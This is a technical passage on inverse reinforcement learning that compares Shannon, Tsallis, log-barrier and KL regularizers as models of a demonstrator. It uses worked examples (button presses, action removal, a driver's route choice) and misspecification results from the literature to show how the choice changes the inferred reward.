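Behavior under different dynamics can rule out a regularizer even if the reward is unrestricted, because a single reward must explain the behavior under all of them. In the two-button example, the second environment reverses the effects of the buttons, and the only nonzero reward is 1 for pressing left in B. With Shannon entropy, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first demonstrator presses left with probability 0.335 in A and 0.844 in B, and the second with probability 0.613 in A and 0.632 in B.

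For each state, we can infer how much more the demonstrator values pressing left than right, and then add the two gaps. Potential shaping cancels out of this sum in both environments, so the correct regularizer must give the same sum in both.

| Assumed regularizer | Sum in the first environment | Sum in the second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1 | 1 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Log barrier | 3.73 | 2.09 |

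Changing λ multiplies both sums in a row by the same factor, so it cannot make them equal. No reward explains both demonstrators under Tsallis entropy or the log barrier. But the example gives only one equation, and many other regularizers would satisfy it. The test also assumes that both demonstrators have the same regularizer and strength. It cannot detect a habit of pressing a particular button, because that has the same effect as a reward for pressing it.

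### Removing an action

A simpler experiment is to change the available actions. Suppose a demonstrator in a single-state problem follows the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and we remove the first action. We infer the value gap between the other two actions from the original policy and use it to predict the new policy.

| Assumed regularizer | Inferred gap at λ = 1 | Predicted policy for actions 2 and 3 |
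|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.41 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| KL, reference renormalized | depends on the reference | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.10 | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Log barrier | 1.67 | (0.68, 0.32) |

The removal frees half of the probability. Under Shannon entropy, this half goes to the remaining actions in proportion to their old probabilities. Under Tsallis entropy it is split equally among them, and under the log barrier about three quarters of it goes to the second action. The strength λ does not affect this split, because changing λ rescales the inferred gap and the regularizer together.

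With 400 choices from the smaller menu, the standard error of the second action's frequency is about 0.025. This is small enough to separate the log barrier from Shannon entropy fairly clearly, but the Tsallis prediction is only two standard errors from the Shannon prediction. The experiment cannot distinguish Shannon entropy from a KL penalty if the reference policy keeps its proportions on the smaller menu. A rationally inattentive agent, as in Matějka and McKay's model, would choose a new reference policy for that menu, so its behavior could change in other ways.

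### Actions that never appear

An action's absence from the data does not by itself rule out a steep regularizer. Suppose a demonstrator takes the better of two actions in all 1,000 recorded decisions. This has at least about a 5 percent chance of happening if the other action's probability is 0.003 or less in each decision. Shannon entropy makes the probability that low when the value gap between the actions is at least 5.8λ, and the log barrier does so when the gap is at least about 333λ. Both gaps are possible if the reward is unrestricted.

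The missing action is evidence against a steep regularizer only if we can bound the reward. If we knew that the gap was at most 3λ, a demonstrator regularized by Shannon entropy would take the worse action at least 4.7 percent of the time, and the chance of not seeing it in 100 decisions would be less than 1 percent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect most sensible algorithms that assume every action has positive probability to treat an unused action as merely unlikely.

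### When a wrong model still gives a usable reward

Skalse and Abate (2022) use two standards for a usable reward. The stricter one requires the inferred reward to rank all policies by their ordinary return in the same order as the true reward. If the analyst assumes Shannon entropy, the inferred reward is guaranteed to meet this standard when only λ is wrong, but not when the demonstrator follows any other rule. With a log-barrier demonstrator, for example, there are some true rewards for which the analyst would infer a reward that ranks policies differently.

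The weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann rationality model meets it under many kinds of error. This model applies softmax to the ordinary action values, which do not include any future entropy bonus. The demonstrator must give every action positive probability and choose the optimal actions most often, but the other probabilities can follow any pattern. The guarantee does not extend to Shannon regularization, under which the agent may prefer a suboptimal action because it leads to more opportunities to randomize. A model that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates no error.

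Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of an error by a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies alike. In a single state, we compute it by subtracting each list's average from its entries, scaling each list to length 1, and taking half the distance between the two lists. The table shows this distance for an analyst who observes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and assumes Shannon entropy with λ = 1.

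| Demonstrator's actual regularizer | True rewards, lowest set to zero | Distance from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, λ = 2 | (1.83, 0.81, 0) | 0 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.06 |
| Log barrier | (3, 1.67, 0) | 0.07 |
| KL, reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0, 0.18, 0.88) | 0.98 |

An error in λ changes only the scale of the reward, while an error in the shape of Ω changes the spacing between the actions' rewards, which can alter the ranking of policies that mix those actions. The error in the reference produces almost the opposite reward. Shape errors can be larger when some actions are rare. For a Tsallis demonstrator with the policy (0.6, 0.39, 0.01), the distance is 0.13.

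### Small errors in the model

The same 2024 paper proves that, for any model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward, two nearly identical policies can come from very different rewards. With two actions and softmax at λ = 1, the first action has probability 0.5025 under the reward (0.01, 0) and 0.4975 under (0, 0.01). The rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. This distance ignores scale, so it overstates the practical difference. Choosing the wrong action in this example loses only 0.01 in reward.

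A nearly correct discount factor also does not guarantee a similar ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would lead to one, but their 2024 paper proves that, however small the error, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be at least 0.5 unless actions have no effect on where the agent goes. The theorem applies whenever potential shaping leaves behavior unchanged, so no choice of Ω avoids the problem. The paper proves a similar result for errors in the transition law when rewards can depend on the next state.

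Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst uses 0.91. The inferred reward may then include any potential shaping computed with 0.91. If the potential η is 1,000 in B and 0 in A, this shaping acts like a penalty of 10 for entering B under the true discount factor. Restricting the size or form of the reward can rule out such cases, but the restricted class must still contain the true reward.

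Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) allow for this kind of error in their guarantees. Let ε_mis be the largest difference in regularized return, over all candidate rewards, between the demonstrator's actual behavior and the behavior the model predicts. With K demonstrators, the bound on each demonstrator's shortfall rises from ε̂ to ε̂ + 2Kε_mis. More data cannot reduce the added term. For two demonstrators, this term is 4ε_mis, and it is divided by κσ sin²(θ₂/2) in the bound for new environments. When θ₂ is 10 degrees, an ε_mis of 0.001 adds about 0.53/(κσ) to that bound.

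Inverse reinforcement learning still produces a definite reward when its model of the demonstrator is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this the model-implied reward, meaning the reward that would explain the behavior if the demonstrator regularized with Shannon entropy. It exists for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and a normalization makes it unique, but it may not be the reward the demonstrator pursues. The paper also proves that, with fixed dynamics and discounting, log π is enough to compare the values of any two policies. If the model is wrong, these comparisons are still correct for the model-implied reward but may be wrong for the true one.

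### Optimizing under a different regularizer

An inferred reward reproduces the observed policy only when the agent optimizes it with the same regularizer used to infer it. The table shows the results of inferring a reward from the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under each regularizer, then optimizing that reward under every regularizer, with λ = 1 throughout.

| Reward inferred under | Optimized with Shannon | Optimized with Tsallis, q = 2 | Optimized with the log barrier | No regularizer |
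|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.76, 0.24, 0) | (0.39, 0.32, 0.29) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | (0.39, 0.32, 0.29) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Log barrier | (0.76, 0.20, 0.04) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (1, 0, 0) |

Some of these differences come from scale, and a different λ would reduce them. Dropping the regularizer gives the same policy in every row because all three rewards rank the first action highest. In sequential problems, however, the optimal policy without a regularizer can depend on how the analyst inferred the reward.

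Suppose a driver takes a toll road 40 percent of the time and an old road 60 percent of the time. The old road then splits into three streets, which the driver uses equally. There are no other choices and no discounting. Under Shannon entropy with λ = 1, the inferred reward is log π, which totals −0.92 for the toll road and −1.61 for the old road followed by any one street. An agent that maximizes this reward without a regularizer takes the toll road. Under a KL penalty with a uniform reference in each state, the totals are −0.22 and 0.18, so the agent takes the old road. Both models fit the driver's behavior exactly, but their rewards lead to different roads because removing the Shannon regularizer also removes its bonus for randomizing among the three streets.

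### Evidence from people

A good fit in one environment is weak evidence that the regularizer is right, since a flexible reward can compensate for a wrong one. Both papers by Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. These differences show that the standard models are not exactly right, but they don't show which alternative would be better.

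In route choice, Mai, Chan and Jaillet found that a strength λ that varies between states fit their taxi data better than a constant one, but they did not compare different shapes of Ω. The Google Maps application that Rawat and Rust describe produced better routes, but this does not show that travelers' mistakes follow the softmax formula.

The deliberate randomizing in Agranov and Ortoleva's laboratory experiment is consistent with many convex regularizers. A more informative test would fit several regularizers to choices from some menus and compare their predictions for other menus, as in the action-removal example. It would also vary the stakes, because the regularizers differ most when one action is much worse than another.

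### Shannon entropy as a default

Convenience is a good reason to use Shannon entropy. Its gradient and conjugate have simple formulas, the likelihood stays finite when the demonstrator makes a rare mistake, and its statistical theory is more developed than that of other regularizers. Rawat and Rust describe the extreme value assumption, which leads to the same softmax formula, as restrictive, but note that it greatly reduces the computation. Even if the regularizer has the wrong shape, the errors may be small when we predict behavior in the environment where we collected the data.

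Shannon entropy is hardest to justify when we need the values of rarely chosen actions, or predictions after a large change in the available actions or the dynamics. It turns a small probability into a precise value gap, but the precision comes from the assumed formula. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* warns that the wrong shock distribution can substantially bias estimated payoffs, and that in dynamic models it also changes the continuation value. Shannon entropy is also a poor choice when the demonstrator has a strong habit or is known to rule actions out.

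Analysts can check how much the choice of regularizer matters by repeating the inference with a sparse regularizer, the log barrier and a plausible non-uniform reference. In the action-removal example, the three symmetric regularizers predict that the demonstrator will choose the second action 55 to 68 percent of the time. If the analyst would make the same decision anywhere in that range, Shannon entropy is a reasonable choice. Otherwise, a few hundred observations from the smaller menu would help more than additional data from the original one.
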